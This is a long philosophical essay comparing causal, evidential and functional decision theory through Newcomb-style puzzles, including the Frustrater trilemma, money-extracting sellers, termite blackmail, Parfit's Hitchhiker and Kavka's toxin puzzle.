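Spencer's argument targets CDT and assumes the agent values money linearly. The proof in *A Trilemma* drops both restrictions. It also changes the Frustrater's rule slightly. If he expects the agent to take the envelope, he tosses a coin to decide which box gets the whole $100, so each box always holds either $100 or nothing. The agent need only prefer an even chance of $100 to a certain $40.

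The argument relies heavily on a lemma called Limited Stochastic Dominance. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 100. One ticket pays $100 if the number is 30 or below, and another pays $100 if it is 50 or below. The lemma implies that the agent should prefer the second ticket.

The essay derives this from Statewise Preference Dominance alone, but that is not enough. If the number is between 31 and 50, only the second ticket pays. The proof needs Causal/Evidential Dominance to conclude that an agent who learned this would prefer the second ticket, since the agent would be choosing between a certain $100 and a certain $0. For every other number, both tickets pay the same. Causal/Evidential Dominance does not cover ties, so the proof also needs a rule that an agent is indifferent between acts certain to yield the same outcome. With these additions, the lemma follows from Statewise Preference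 Dominance.

The contradiction then follows in five steps:

1. In Room 2, the agent prefers at least one box to the envelope. If their credence that A holds the $100 is 0.5 or more, A is at least as good as an even chance of $100, which they prefer to $40. If it is lower, the same is true of B.
2. The agent will therefore take a box, and will win $100 only if the Frustrater makes a mistake. The chance of this is 1 − r.
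3. By Causal/Evidential Dominance, Room 1's $35 is better than a certain $0 and worse than a certain $100. By Continuity, there is some probability t such that a t chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, is exactly as good as $35. If the agent values money linearly, t is 0.35.
4. If 1 − r is less than t, the lemma and Transitivity imply that the agent prefers Room 1.
5. The Guaranteed Principle implies that the agent prefers Room 2.

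Step 4 corrects an error in the essay. A commenter noticed that the original argument had the agent avoiding an inaccurate Frustrater when it should avoid an accurate one. The essay now requires the error rate to be below t, but it still defines t as the chance of the *bad* outcome. With Spencer's figures, t is then 0.65, and the argument implies that the agent would choose Room 1 when facing a Frustrater with an error rate of 0.5, even though Room 2 would be worth $50. Defining t as the chance of the good outcome fixes the problem.

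Step 1 is open to an objection. If the agent is more than 50% confident that A holds the money, the lemma compares A with an even gamble that wins only when A holds the money. Someone might like an even chance of $100 on a coin toss without liking a gamble tied to where the Frustrater hid the money. We can avoid this objection with an imaginary act, Toss, in which the agent tosses a fair coin that the Frustrater cannot predict and takes A on heads and B on tails. Toss gives an even chance of the money wherever it is. The agent would therefore prefer Toss to the envelope on learning where the money was, so by Statewise Preference Dominance they should prefer it now. Suppose they also liked the envelope at least as much as either box. On learning that the coin would land heads, they would like the envelope at least as much as Toss, because Toss would then amount to taking A. The same holds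 for tails and B. By the weak form of Statewise Preference Dominance, they should like the envelope at least as much as Toss now, which contradicts the earlier result. So they must prefer one of the boxes to the envelope.

The proof works for any outcomes with the right ranking, so the author uses it to answer the Bomb case. In this version, Room 1 contains a bomb that burns the agent to death. A cookie replaces the $40, a year of torment followed by death replaces the empty box, and enough years of bliss to make an even gamble on torment or bliss better than the cookie replace the $100. If the Frustrater is accurate enough, an agent who obeys the other four principles chooses the bomb over a room where they could have had a cookie. They do so every time, whereas a follower of FDT in Bomb almost never meets a live bomb. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that only FDT leads to horrifying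 choices, though the proof needs only the difference between $35 and $40.

### Preferences over acts nobody offers

The menu in Room 2 doesn't include Toss or the gambles that Continuity and the lemma require. The proof assumes that the agent still has settled preferences about them, and that considering them doesn't change its ranking of the real options. CDT can violate the second assumption when the menu actually changes.

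In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow describes three boxes, A, B and C. A predictor who expects the agent to take A puts $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. If he expects B, he puts the $100 in C and the bill in A, and if he expects C, he puts the $100 in A and the bill in B. He is right 80% of the time, and his errors are split evenly between the other two boxes. If only A and B are available, B's expected value under CDT is $70 higher than A's, however likely the agent thinks she is to choose each. By the same calculation, CDT ranks C above B when only those two are available, and A above C when only those two are. These pairwise preferences form a cycle, which violates Transitivity.

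Removing an option nobody should take can also reverse CDT's ranking of the remaining options. In Gallow's Three Doors, door X costs the agent $100 and door P pays $100. Door Q pays $101 if an infallible predictor expected X, and otherwise nothing. An agent who thinks they will probably choose X is confident that Q holds $101, so CDT ranks Q above P. Without X, the agent knows that Q is empty, so CDT ranks P first.

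The proof still works if "prefers" always means "ranks higher by the credences the agent has at that moment". CDT can then assign a value to any imaginary gamble without supposing anyone has offered it, and its ranking is transitive. But a philosopher who thinks preferences make sense only among available options could accept the five principles for sets of options an agent actually faces and reject steps 1 and 3.

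Ideally, the correct theory's ranking of options would not depend on how likely the agent thought each choice was. Gallow calls such theories stable, and proves that under mild assumptions none can satisfy a close relative of Statewise Preference Dominance. The proof uses two acts, A and B, and a state whose probability is, say, 0.2 whichever act the agent chooses. In that state, A pays 1 and B pays nothing. Otherwise, the chosen act pays nothing and the other would have paid 1. A is better in the first case and the two acts are symmetrical in the second, so by the sure-thing principle A is better overall.

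But what the agent expects from each act depends on which one they choose. After choosing A, they would expect 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, a gap of 0.6 in B's favour. After choosing B, they would expect 1 from A and 0 from B, a gap of 1 in A's favour. Gallow shows that the sure-thing principle also lets us widen the first gap to 1 without changing the ranking, because this amounts to ignoring states in which both acts yield the same. The acts are then symmetrical and should be equally good, which is a contradiction. Stability would make the proof's imaginary comparisons safer, but it would require giving up something very like one of the proof's premises.

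Spencer also assumes that an agent cannot choose a room and a box together in a single act. If she could, CDT would assign a value of at least $50 to the plan of entering Room 2 and taking the better-looking box, and the preference for Room 1 would disappear.

### Whether functional decision theory keeps the other four

*An Opinionated Introduction* states, without proof, that FDT recommends Room 2 and the envelope. This is easy to check if the Frustrater predicts by modelling the agent's decision procedure. The plan of taking the envelope is worth $40, the plan of taking a box $100(1 − r), and Room 1 $35. But giving the right answer in Two Rooms does not show that FDT satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in every case.

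FDT violates the Guaranteed Principle. Suppose an agent sees that a reliable predictor has deposited $1,000,000 in her account. He made the deposit because he expected that, on seeing it, she would enter an empty room instead of one where she would receive $1,000. Neither room offers any further choice. She will have exactly $1,000,000 if she enters the first room and $1,001,000 if she enters the second, so the Guaranteed Principle requires her to enter the second. This is Transparent Newcomb with rooms in place of boxes, and FDT requires her to enter the first room.

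The example generalizes because a decision that forces a sum also guarantees it. When each room has only one possible payoff, the Guaranteed Principle is equivalent to Causal/Evidential Dominance. Anyone who rejects Causal/Evidential Dominance must therefore reject the Guaranteed Principle as Spencer states it. His reason for the principle includes the premise that a certain $40 is better than a certain $35, and he anticipates that one-boxers who object to causal dominance reasoning might object to his principle too. So FDT gives up at least two of the five principles, while CDT gives up only one.

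A defender of FDT can repair the argument by restricting the Guaranteed Principle to cases where the agent would receive the two sums whatever anyone had predicted, and where no prediction of these choices affects any other situation the agent might have faced. The envelope's $40 and Room 1's $35 meet these conditions, so the contradiction remains. The $1,001,000 does not, because it includes a million that depends on a prediction. If FDT evaluates whole plans, it satisfies the restricted principle. The plan of entering the room and taking the known option is worth $n, so the best plan is worth at least $n, while the other room is worth less than $n. The proof is stronger because it now relies on a weaker premise, which CDT still violates.

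FDT's choice of the envelope also depends on how the Frustrater makes his predictions. If he reads a gene that influences which box people take but does not model their reasoning, FDT values the boxes as CDT does and recommends one of them. A follower of FDT who chose a whole plan would then enter Room 2, take a box and usually find it empty, ending up poorer than the CDT agent, who gets $35. Bentham's Bulldog objects that two methods of prediction that always agree should never call for different choices. He also argues that unless a predictor runs exactly the agent's own algorithm, there is no fact about what he would have predicted if that algorithm had returned something else. If so, nobody can prove that FDT satisfies any of these principles in cases with ordinary, imperfect predictors. *An Opinionated Introduction* treats the lack of a theory of such suppositions as a problem for everyone.

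Statewise Preference Dominance raises a different difficulty, because FDT can obey it only if the Frustrater's prediction covers the choice of someone who knows what is in the boxes, and the Frustrater predicts only the choice of someone who cannot see into them. Suppose Room 2 also contains a ticket that pays $1 less than whatever is in Box A, and the Frustrater treats people he expects to take the ticket like those he expects to take the envelope. An FDT agent prefers the ticket, worth about $49, to Box A, which is worth almost nothing if the Frustrater is very accurate. If a bystander unexpectedly revealed where the money was, the same agent would prefer Box A, since it pays $1 more than the ticket in every case. That agent obeys Causal/Evidential Dominance and violates Statewise Preference Dominance, as an EDT agent does. So in the case the proof relies on, FDT need not reject dominance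 between certain outcomes to avoid the contradiction, and the paper's reason for rejecting that principle instead of Statewise Preference Dominance has to come from separate objections to EDT.

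## The costs of keeping dominance between certain outcomes

A decision theorist who keeps Causal/Evidential Dominance, Transitivity and Continuity has to give up either the Guaranteed Principle or Statewise Preference Dominance. CDT violates the Guaranteed Principle, which is why its followers take $35 when they could walk next door and get $40. EDT violates Statewise Preference Dominance. Critics have built cases in which followers of each theory lose money because of these violations, and defenders of CDT have tried to repair it in several ways.

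### A seller who profits from causal reasoning

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A box he buys therefore contains money only if she made a mistake:

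Buying a box: 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

A CDT buyer, by contrast, knows that at least one box contains money whatever she predicted. His credences for each box being full therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them must be at least 0.5.

Buying the better-looking box, under CDT: at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

He buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

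The seller can profit even if she is right only 51% of the time, by using $2.02 in place of the $3. CDT then values one of the boxes at least a cent above its price, while the buyer loses about a cent on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think most people are at least this predictable, and mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over 2.2 million rounds. A buyer could protect himself by tossing a coin she cannot predict, but CDT never strictly prefers the coin. The seller can also watch for coin tosses and empty the boxes when she sees one, which makes tossing a bad choice under CDT too.

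A second version turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she promises to cancel the offer if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows that he would buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He could have lost nothing by refusing both offers. This violates the Guaranteed Principle, with $0 and −$0.20 replacing the $40 and $35.

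Spencer does not think a sure loss of this kind proves an agent irrational. In his case of the CDT agent who takes both boxes and then bets on the predictor, he treats her earlier and later selves as two players in a game. With a 90% accurate predictor, they value the four plans as follows, with the earlier self's value first:

| | Bet that the prediction was right | Bet that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
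| Take one box | −25, 55 | 25, 25 |
| Take both boxes | −15, −15 | 35, −45 |

The earlier self does better by taking both boxes, and the later self does better by betting that the prediction was right, whatever the other does. They end up with −15 each when they could have had 25 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players can both do worse than if they had cooperated.

The two selves disagree because the first choice is new evidence about the prediction, and Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that an agent's preferences may change when such an event comes between two decisions. In the buyer's case, the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, and he learns nothing about it between Monday and Tuesday. He pays on Monday only because under CDT he forecasts Tuesday's purchase as he would any other event, but on Tuesday he chooses as if his choice were no evidence about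 the boxes.

### Valuing later acts like present ones

*Frustration and Delay* isolates this difference between present and future acts. One of two boxes holds $1,000,000. The agent can take box A now, take box B now, or accept $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. A brain scan has already found a signature that makes it, say, 99% likely that she will end up with a particular box, and the experimenters have put the million in the other one. Accepting the $1,000 neither affects nor gives evidence about her signature, her eventual choice of box or the location of the million.

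Accept $1,000 and choose later: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

Take the better-looking box now: at least 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

An agent who follows CDT turns down the $1,000, although accepting it would make her $1,000 richer and change nothing else. The argument does not use the Guaranteed Principle or assume that the agent knows she will follow CDT later.

A natural repair is a plan-based CDT, which values a later act exactly as it would value the same act now. It values accepting $1,000 and then taking box B at $1,000 more than taking box B immediately, so the agent accepts the money. She also enters Room 2 if the Frustrater has already made his prediction, because the theory values entering and then taking the better-looking box at $50 or more. Her preference between the rooms now satisfies the Guaranteed Principle. But she still takes a box once inside, and against a 90%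 accurate Frustrater she leaves with $10 on average instead of the $35 she would have had without the repair.

The repair also doesn't secure the Guaranteed Principle in general, because the later self may act on different evidence. Suppose Room 2 contains a $40 envelope and a box, and the box holds $100 if an accurate predictor expected the agent to enter. If she enters, she will conclude that the box is full and take it. But she now thinks there is only a 20% chance that she will enter, and so only about a 20% chance that the box is full, which makes entering and then taking the box worth about $20 to her. She would like to enter and take the envelope, but she knows she wouldn't stick to that plan, so she chooses the $35.

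She could avoid this by carrying out whichever plan looked best at the start. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT that works this way, and point out that an agent who follows it refuses to pay the $0.20 but still buys a box. Her choice can also depend on whether she faced a trivial decision earlier. Suppose a predictor scans her on Friday for a Newcomb problem on Saturday. If her first decision is on Saturday, she takes both boxes, but if she also had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, she takes one box, because on Thursday she would have wanted to commit to that.

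### Risk aversion and unspecific evidence

Two other replies aim to show that CDT can permit taking the Frustrater's envelope. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, explains the envelope's appeal as ordinary caution, using Lara Buchak's theory of risk. In that theory, an option is worth the utility of its worst outcome plus each successive improvement in utility weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function expressing the agent's attitude to risk. Ordinary expected utility is the case where r(p) = p. Solomon uses r(p) = p² and an agent whose credence is 0.5 that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 0.25 that he predicted each box. Either box then has a 0.75 chance of holding at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of holding $100.

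Either box: 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25

Envelope: $40

Solomon admits that this makes the envelope permissible but not compulsory, because an agent who is confident enough that the Frustrater predicted the envelope will prefer a box. If e is her credence in that prediction and she divides the rest equally between the two boxes, each box is worth $25(1 + e²), which is more than $40 once e is above about 0.77. An agent who settles on the envelope against a 90% accurate Frustrater already has a credence above that. Solomon replies that a causal decision theorist shouldn't want the envelope to be compulsory, since the only argument for making it compulsory depends on treating one's own choice as evidence.

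The reply also depends on the size of the prize. Suppose one box always holds $200 and the other is empty, and a coin toss decides which is which if the Frustrater predicts the envelope. The same cautious agent values an even chance of $200 at 0.5² × $200 = $50, so she takes a box again. Against a 90% accurate Frustrater, she values her prospects in Room 2 at 0.1² × $200 = $2, and she prefers Room 1.

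This kind of caution also conflicts with Statewise Preference Dominance. In a lottery that Solomon discusses, which goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, the agent holds one of a hundred tickets. She can have one unit of utility for certain, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, two units on tickets 2 to 11 and one unit on the rest. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 0.9901, so she takes the certain unit. If she learned that she held one of the first eleven tickets, the gamble would be worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 and she would prefer it. If she learned that she held any other ticket, she would be indifferent. Statewise Preference Dominance therefore requires her to take the gamble. A causal decision theorist who adopts this theory gives up two principles, one more than in ordinary CDT.

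Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, argues that the agent should not have precise credences about the boxes. In a similar case, you draw a ball from a container of coloured balls, some of which have red spots. You know only that exactly three are blue and that one of those has a spot. Your credence that the ball has a spot, given that it is blue, should be 1/3, but you have no basis for any particular credence that it has a spot. Likewise, the agent can learn from the Frustrater's record how likely each prediction is *given* her choice, which is all EDT requires. CDT requires her unconditional credence in each prediction, and her evidence doesn't determine one. The value of the boxes then cannot be calculated under CDT, so CDT cannot rule out choosing the envelope.

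This version of CDT cannot calculate anything in Newcomb's problem either. Borchert suggests adding causal dominance to CDT as a separate principle, which restores two-boxing. In the Frustrater, the theory still gives no advice, and an agent who expects to pick a box will still have reason to prefer Room 1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a more definite rule, under which the agent considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the one least favourable to it. An agent who follows this rule takes the envelope, refuses the seller's boxes and still two-boxes. However, she would value a fair coin toss between the Frustrater's boxes at $50 under every distribution, and so would prefer the toss to the envelope. Whichever way the coin landed, she would prefer the envelope once she learned the result. These preferences violate Statewise Preference Dominance, so this version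 of CDT escapes Spencer's objection by giving up the same principle as EDT.

### Two boxes and the envelope

Spencer and Wells think a rational agent takes both of Newcomb's boxes but also the Frustrater's envelope. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems to show how hard it is to find a theory that does both. The agent can take box A, take box B, take an envelope containing $40, or pay $20 for the same envelope. One predictor divides $200 between the boxes. He puts all of it in B if he expects her to take A, all of it in A if he expects her to take B, and $100 in each if he expects her to leave with the envelope. A second predictor adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if he expects her to pay.

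| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted take envelope | Predicted pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
| Box B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Take envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Pay for envelope | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

Someone who accepts both of Spencer and Wells's verdicts should take the envelope without paying. Paying is like one-boxing, since it gives up $20 in every column for a reward that is already either in place or not. Taking a box is as risky as in the original Frustrater.

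If the predictors are perfect, EDT recommends paying, which it values at $60. CDT recommends a box, because at least one box is worth at least $60 more than the envelope. Some philosophers, including MacAskill in earlier work, have looked favourably on averaging the two theories' values, with a weight α on EDT and 1 − α on CDT, but no weight makes the envelope best. Paying beats the envelope by $20 under EDT and loses to it by $20 under CDT, so paying has the higher average whenever α is above 0.5. The box CDT recommends loses to the envelope by $40 under EDT and beats it by at least $60 under CDT, so that box has the higher average whenever α is below 0.6.

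Two recent theories that recommend taking the envelope in the original Frustrater also fail here. Gallow's recommends taking a box, and would do so even without the second predictor, because the boxes hold $200 rather than $100. Spencer's own theory, from a separate 2021 paper, recommends paying the $20.

A cruder rule does recommend the envelope. It discards every option that another option causally dominates, then follows EDT among the rest. This eliminates paying, and EDT then ranks the envelope above the boxes. The rule also recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, choosing Room 2 in Two Rooms, and buying nothing from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller. But it violates Transitivity. If a guaranteed $500,000 is added as an option in Newcomb's problem, pairwise comparisons rank one-boxing above the $500,000, the $500,000 above two-boxing, and two-boxing above one-boxing. The rule's recommendations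 can also change because of a tiny probability. If there were one chance in a billion that one-boxing would pay a dollar more than two-boxing, two-boxing would no longer be dominant and the rule would recommend one-boxing.

### Paying not to know

EDT avoids these troubles with the Frustrater, but because it violates Statewise Preference Dominance, its followers would pay $1 not to learn what is in Newcomb's large box. The price can be much higher. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* describes a scoundrel who has looked into the box and will tell the agent what it contains unless she pays him $500,000. The predictor has foreseen whether she will pay and what she will finally choose. If he is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent reasons:

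Pay, then one-box in ignorance: 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $500,000 = $490,000

Refuse, learn the contents and two-box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She pays, and would have paid up to $979,000. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* puts the limit at $998,999 when the predictor is almost perfect. An FDT agent keeps the $500,000, hears the news and one-boxes anyway.

Isaacs and Levinstein criticize EDT but do not consider cases like this the most damaging, because the agent pays to stop her later self from making a choice she now expects to be bad. CDT has a similar weakness. *An Opinionated Introduction* notes that before the prediction, a CDT agent would pay the scoundrel $500,000 to force her to one-box, even though she could one-box for free.

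*A Trilemma* also claims, too strongly, that anyone who rejects Statewise Preference Dominance and keeps the other four principles can end up paying to avoid information. Suppose the predictor forecast only what the agent would do without the scoundrel's news. An EDT agent would have one-boxed, so the large box is almost certainly full, and learning its contents will lead her to take the extra $1,000 as well. She would therefore pay for the news, even though her preferences violate Statewise Preference Dominance. An agent would pay to avoid the news only if a prediction, or some other correlation, covered what she would do once informed.

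Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case they think is worse for EDT, because the payment does not protect the agent from anything. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. They show him a light twice and erase his memory in between. Each time, the light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too, and he is certain he will decide the same way each time. He now sees a red light.

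If John is someone who doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, the light may be red only because he paid on the first occasion, so it is weaker evidence of torture. In a version where the light's brightness also varies, which avoids a dispute about how to reason after memory loss, the probability falls to about 87%. EDT therefore recommends paying. But the captors torture payers just as often as everyone else. Paying only makes red lights more frequent, which makes each one weaker evidence of torture. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar.

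### Letters about termites

The letter about termites from *Cheating Death in Damascus* belongs to the same family. Philosophers know the case as XOR Blackmail, because the predictor writes only if the agent has termites or will pay, but not both, although Yudkowsky objects in *termite dilemma*, a LessWrong entry, that it is not what people normally mean by blackmail. *An Opinionated Introduction* gives a version in which the agent starts out 50% confident that she has termites, which would cost her 100,000 units of utility, and the predictor asks for 10. Once the message arrives, EDT values paying at −10 and refusing at −100,000. Judged before any message, the two policies look quite different:

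Pay if asked: 0.5 × (−100,000) + 0.5 × (−10) = −50,005

Refuse if asked: 0.5 × (−100,000) = −50,000

Being willing to pay only affects when she receives the message, which comes when her house is sound, and doesn't reduce the risk of termites.

Ahmed denies that EDT recommends paying. *An Opinionated Introduction* says he is mistaken, but allows that so good a philosopher may turn out to be right. He is right only if paying gives the agent no evidence about termites beyond what she already has. Ellery Eells's "tickle defense" of EDT, which also underlies the usual reply to the smoking lesion problem, is an argument of this kind. An agent who felt inclined to refuse would conclude from the message that she had termites, and would see no point in paying.

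The tickle defense has two problems here. First, the predictor forecasts the payment and not just the inclination to pay, so if he is accurate even about people who change their minds, paying is still strong evidence that there are no termites. Second, if the inclination did make the act uninformative, it would do so in Newcomb's problem too, so an EDT agent who refused the predictor's demand on these grounds would also have to take both boxes.

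*A Trilemma* adds a variant called OR Blackmail, in which the predictor writes to everyone who has termites, would pay, or both. The predictor demands $1,000. Termites would cause $100,000 in damage, and the prior probability of having them is again 50%. Willingness to pay is unrelated to having termites.

| | Termites (50%) | No termites (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposed to pay | Email arrives, −$101,000 | Email arrives, −$1,000 | −$51,000 |
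| Disposed to refuse | Email arrives, −$100,000 | No email, $0 | −$50,000 |

An EDT agent who receives the email expects to lose $51,000 if she pays and $100,000 if she refuses, because people who refuse receive the email only if they have termites. She therefore pays, and would have paid any demand below $50,000. Yet people disposed to pay lose $1,000 more on average than people disposed to refuse. Those disposed to pay do so every time here, whereas in XOR Blackmail they pay only when they have no termites.

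Defenders of EDT often argue that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. That argument counts against EDT in these cases, and *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) gives another such case. A player sees how a fair coin landed and says "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted her strategy then tries to guess how the coin landed. EDT recommends saying "Up" for heads and "Down" for tails, which reveals the coin to the demon and earns 42 on average. Gallow's causal theory recommends saying "Up" either way, which gives the demon no information about the coin and earns 127 on average. The difference comes mainly from a payoff of 400 that she receives if the coin lands heads and the demon guesses wrong. If that payoff were less than 60, EDT would earn more, although neither theory's recommendation would change. Weatherson concludes that proponents of EDT cannot consistently appeal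 to average winnings. FDT is different because it evaluates the whole strategy, and it would also recommend saying "Up" either way.

### Comparison with the bomb

In Bomb, an FDT agent takes an option while certain that another would turn out better. Most of the agents who lose out in this section don't knowingly choose the worse outcome. The EDT agent who pays the termite predictor doesn't know whether she has termites, and the CDT agent who buys a box doesn't know it is empty. Even the agent who settles for $35 expects she would do worse in Room 2. If knowingly choosing the worse of two certain outcomes is the most serious mistake an agent can make, then FDT's verdict in Bomb is worse than any of these choices.

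FDT looks better when we consider how often its followers suffer and what they get in return. *A Trilemma* describes a grimmer version of OR Blackmail, in which the predictor sends a message saying that either an atrocity once killed a million people or the agent will burn herself to death with a bomb. An altruistic EDT agent who would die to make the atrocity much less likely sets off the bomb, and so does every agent like her who receives the message, but their deaths don't change whether the atrocity happened. Followers of FDT almost never face the live bomb, and where FDT does require frequent sacrifices, as in the leg-cutting case, the policy has usually brought them a larger benefit.

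A critic who judges acts by what the agent knows now will reject this comparison, and can add that an EDT agent who has read the email is choosing by what she knows. The buyer's loss of $0.20 to Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller is harder to excuse. The buyer has the same evidence about the boxes on both days, only the seller gains from his policy, and he could have kept his money by refusing both times. Although the sum is trivial, this loss is a more serious fault in orthodox CDT than a rare death is in FDT.

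None of this shows that we should give up dominance between certain outcomes. The crude rule that discards causally dominated options before following EDT never violates it. An agent who follows that rule pays $100 to avoid the bomb, buys nothing from the seller, and refuses the scoundrel, John's captors and the termite predictor. The rule's circular preferences are a defect, and they may let someone else take the agent's money, but they come from how the rule ranks uncertain options. A critic of FDT can reasonably prefer that problem to a theory that has an agent burn to death when she knows she could pay $100 instead.

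## Whether a good plan makes each of its steps rational

The CDT agent who settles for $35 in Two Rooms could avoid that loss by planning in advance to enter Room 2 and take the envelope, and then keeping to the plan. The EDT agent who pays in OR Blackmail could do the same by planning to ignore the email. Both face what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice in a series looks right on its own but the series serves the agent badly. A plan solves such a problem only if the agent carries it out, including any steps that no longer look best. Most people who reject Causal/Evidential Dominance think that carrying out a good plan is rational even when the agent is certain that another option would turn out better.

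### The transfer claim

This view relies on the *transfer claim*. Suppose that the best plan, judged by an agent's initial credences and values, has them do A in circumstances C. According to the transfer claim, it is rational for the agent to do A if C arises, even if by then they would prefer something else. If the agent in C is certain that A will turn out worse than an available alternative, the transfer claim contradicts Causal/Evidential Dominance.

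Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, states and then rejects a similar principle about intentions. On this principle, if it is rational to intend to do A later, expecting certain circumstances, then it is rational to do A at that later time if those circumstances hold, whatever the agent then prefers. The condition about circumstances allows someone who planned a picnic to stay home in an unexpected storm. Normally an intention is rational because the intended act is rational, but this principle also allows the act to be rational because the intention was.

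The claim that a good plan makes each of its steps rational has a weaker version, which covers only plans the agent actually adopted, and a stronger one, which covers any plan it would have been best to adopt. FDT needs the stronger version because it recommends Left in Bomb even if the agent never thought about predictors before finding the note.

Both versions need a further restriction, because a good plan gives someone no reason to take its first step if she is unlikely to take the others. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes an alcoholic who enjoys the local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. Suppose a sober evening there is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 5, and a relapse −20. Her best plan is to go and not drink. But if she would drink there with probability p, going is worth 10 − 30p, so she should stay at home unless p is below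 1/6.

### Parfit's Hitchhiker

Derek Parfit devised a case in which the transfer claim looks attractive. In Schmied's version, a traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when Omega drives by. Omega can't make the traveller pay for a ride, and will take them to the city only if he predicts that they will pay him $1,000 on arrival. The traveller is now in the city, at a cash machine.

Suppose the traveller values survival at $1,000,000 and Omega is right 99% of the time. Counting death as zero, the two policies have these expected values before Omega decides:

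Pay on arrival: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010

Keep the money: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

At the cash machine, paying is certain to leave the traveller with $999,000, and not paying with $1,000,000. CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, so Omega leaves nearly all their followers in the desert. FDT recommends paying. The case has the same structure as Transparent Newcomb, with rescue in place of the million-dollar prize.

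Many people who would happily take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem feel that the traveller ought to pay. This supports the transfer claim somewhat, but gratitude and fairness may explain the feeling equally well. If Omega had instead required the traveller to burn $1,000 in an empty room, people would probably feel much less strongly that the traveller ought to do it, although the plan would be just as good.

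### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a case in which nobody gains from the final act. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day and has no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by morning. You need not actually drink anything. If the illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000, the payoffs are:

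| | Drink | Do not drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to drink | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You did not intend to drink | −$10,000 | $0 |

By the afternoon, drinking costs you $10,000 whichever row you are in. You know this at midnight, so you expect not to drink, and someone who expects not to drink can hardly be said to intend to drink. Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention just by deciding to.

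The transfer claim would make the million easy to win. Forming the intention is worthwhile even if you then drink, so drinking would be rational, and you could sincerely intend to do it. Levy considers the objection that the reward makes only the intention rational, because drinking itself earns nothing. One reply is that you promised yourself you would drink. Levy answers that a promise made to yourself purely for gain creates no moral obligation. At most it gives you a practical reason to serve your overall interests, and by the afternoon you serve those better by not drinking. This answer counts only the consequences still to come, a standard the transfer claim disputes, but the claim's defenders still have to explain what you gain by drinking.

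They can say that winning the money required drinking, though this is less clear than in the hitchhiker case, because the scanner detects only an intention, whereas Omega predicts the traveller's act. Kavka imagines you hiring an investigator to find out whether earlier winners drank, and one possible finding is that they drank less often than the losers did. If people can sincerely intend to drink and then change their minds, they can win without drinking. The transfer claim therefore supports drinking only for an agent too clear-headed to form the intention without going through with it. FDT would presumably recommend drinking to the same agent, because their state at midnight depends on what their decision procedure will return in the afternoon.

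### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen developed the best-known defence of keeping to such plans, which he called *resolute choice*. The usual alternative is *sophisticated choice*, in which the agent predicts what they will later prefer and treats that prediction as a constraint on what they can plan. Johanna Thoma illustrates it in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). Before her coffee break, a viewer would most like to watch one episode of a television show, and would rather watch none than two. After one episode, she will prefer watching a second to stopping. A sophisticated viewer foresees this and watches nothing, even though at both times she prefers one episode to none. A resolute viewer watches one and goes back to work.

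McClennen objects that sophisticated choosers pay for something they could have for free. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990) describes an entrepreneur who offers, for a modest fee, to save them from their own later choices. They accept, although, whatever happened, they would do better by performing the service themselves.

Resoluteness is different from physically binding oneself. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, explains that a precommitment device makes it impossible to abandon a course of action or imposes a heavy penalty for doing so. A resolute agent keeps every option open and sticks to the plan despite now preferring something else. This difference affects whether drinking the toxin violates Causal/Evidential Dominance. Once you have hired the hitman, drinking is your best remaining option, so the principle recommends it. A resolute drinker violates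 the principle because refusing is still possible and would certainly be better.

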